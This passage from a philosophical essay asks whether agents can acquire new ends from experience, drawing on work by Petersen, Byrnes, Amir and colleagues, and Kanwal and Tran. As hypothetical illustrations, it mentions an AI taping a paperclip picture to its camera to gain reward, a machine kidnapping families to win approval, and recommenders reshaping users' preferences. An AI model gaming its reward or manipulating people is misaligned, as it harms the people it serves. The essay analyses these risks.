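The choice depends on the weights. Petersen infers that if some weights are better than others, the right ones must capture a further value, such as happiness. But the couple may only have been trying to judge how research bears on culture, and that connecting judgement doesn't require a single value behind both. They then acted for a week as if they had decided, and paid attention to how they slept. An instrumentalist can say they were checking a forecast of their own happiness. They could also have been checking whether they had weighted their objectives correctly, in which case they were learning from experience and not just from how well their existing values fit together.

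Petersen accepts that one could call coherence the fixed goal of such an agent, but he adds that the agent can't pursue coherence alone, because it needs other values to make coherent. His account explains how a machine could settle what an old goal amounts to, and like Richardson's, it favours the familiar.

### New ends or new ways to get reward?

Many AI systems learn by adjusting themselves to get more of a numerical reward. Petersen reports Bostrom's view that reward remains such a system's only end, and that the system just gets better at estimating what leads to it. If the reward depended on seeing piles of paperclips, a clever enough system could get it by taping a picture of paperclips to its camera.

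Byrnes describes a different kind of learner, a future AI that works somewhat like a brain. One process learns about the world, as when someone hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and another changes the AI's desires. If the AI tries something new and finds it rewarding, it will want to do it again. Its desires can then differ from what would be rewarding. Byrnes says he has always avoided cigarettes because he expects that smoking would get him addicted, and he doesn't want to want to smoke. Someone who turns down a reward to protect his present desires must have ends other than reward.

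So an agent can acquire an end through reward without pursuing that end for the sake of reward. Rigoli's test for rats could help detect such ends in a machine. Suppose designers used reward to teach a gardening robot to look after plants, then switched off the reward and told the robot so. If it kept looking after the plants, it would seem to care about them, at least until further training changed its desires again.

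Avoiding rewards is not always wise. Byrnes is right to avoid cigarettes, since smoking them would make him want them whether or not they were worth having. But the man who gave up company after three bad dinners is probably missing a lot. An agent that considers only whether an experience would change its ends will treat dinner invitations and cigarettes alike.

Byrnes is mainly concerned with how far designers should let rewards shape a machine's desires, and he says he has no good solution. If they let the process continue, the desires will come to match the reward very closely, including its mistakes. A machine rewarded for people's approval might kidnap their families to make them approve. If the designers stop the process early, the machine's desires will depend partly on accidents of its training. It will also have to apply an idea like human flourishing to situations unlike any it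 has learned from. Byrnes thinks a person in a strange new situation keeps consulting her own reactions until she knows how she feels about it. A machine whose desires no longer respond to anything might form a preference almost at random, or feel nothing either way.

A commenter on the essay objects that models such as Claude Opus can already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions they picked up from text and training. The commenter adds that people also get much of their morality from their culture. Byrnes anticipates part of this objection in a note, where he doubts that the cases people try on these models are really new, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. If he is right, the models are relying on testimony, which is unavailable where nobody has any experience to report.

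People face the designers' problem too. They can learn too much from a score, as John and Shelley did when they skipped the opera for their step counters, or too little from events, like the professor with his fixed policies. Unlike a simple reinforcement learner, a reasoner can ask what caused a good or bad experience before changing her ends, as Dickinson could with his watermelon. Byrnes thinks human compassion includes a cruder safeguard. On his account, people learn to care about others mostly in their company, and this learning stops when the others are absent. So a man who gets away with cheating an absent friend doesn't gradually learn that his friend doesn't matter. But this kind of safeguard is built in beforehand, so it can't help with a kind of mistake that nothing prepared the learner for.

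### Goals that come from experience, and people whose goals move

Some researchers doubt that an agent needs a reward separate from its picture of the world. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) define a goal as a ranking of patterns of experience, where each pattern assigns a probability to every sequence of actions and observations. The agent treats patterns as the same if it ranks them equally. If someone only wants to get to the park, she treats all six possible routes as the same. If she also wants coffee on the way, she divides them into routes that pass the café and routes that don't.

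This fits musicians and basketball players better than a single score does, because they can enjoy how a whole passage of play fits together. It also means that a person's goals influence what she notices. Someone who cares only about reaching the park has no reason to distinguish the route with the café from any other, so she might walk past the café for years. To learn that she would like to stop there, she needs something other than her present goal to direct her attention, such as the interest and boredom that Millgram describes.

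Amir and colleagues also ask how an agent could choose its goals. Choosing them by further preferences would lead back to the regress of desires, so they suggest that the agent could instead consider how useful a goal would be for organising its behaviour. At the start of a chess game, checkmate is too far off to guide a player's moves, so it is better to aim at controlling the centre. They think a similar test could help with transformative experiences, since a person could consider what kind of outlook a new set of goals would give her.

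This stops the regress, but it tests whether a goal is manageable, not whether it is worth having. Controlling the centre is sensible because it helps win the game. Collecting stamps may be easier to organise one's life around than raising a child, but few people would think that reason enough to prefer it. If being manageable is useful for any goal, as they suggest, an instrumentalist can also say that it is just a very general means.

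An AI designed to serve people's goals can also change those goals. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, point out that a weekend of YouTube recommendations can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan. A system that only had to satisfy people's preferences could succeed by giving them preferences that are easy to satisfy. Kanwal and Tran therefore want designers to consider how a system affects people's preferences over time. They think the changes should be coherent, well grounded in evidence and free from manipulation, that people should be able to endorse them on reflection, and that they should leave people more able to direct their own lives.

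These conditions are sensible, but requiring good grounds means taking a side in the dispute about ends. An instrumentalist can ask whether the fan has accurate beliefs about the music and whether listening to it gets in the way of her other desires. Asking whether she has good grounds for caring about it assumes that experience can provide such grounds. Kanwal and Tran also cite research suggesting that making a choice changes people's preferences most when those preferences were initially weak or uncertain. A listener's first month with an unfamiliar kind of music may therefore be both when she has most to learn from a recommendation and when the company can most easily get her to like whatever it wants her to hear.
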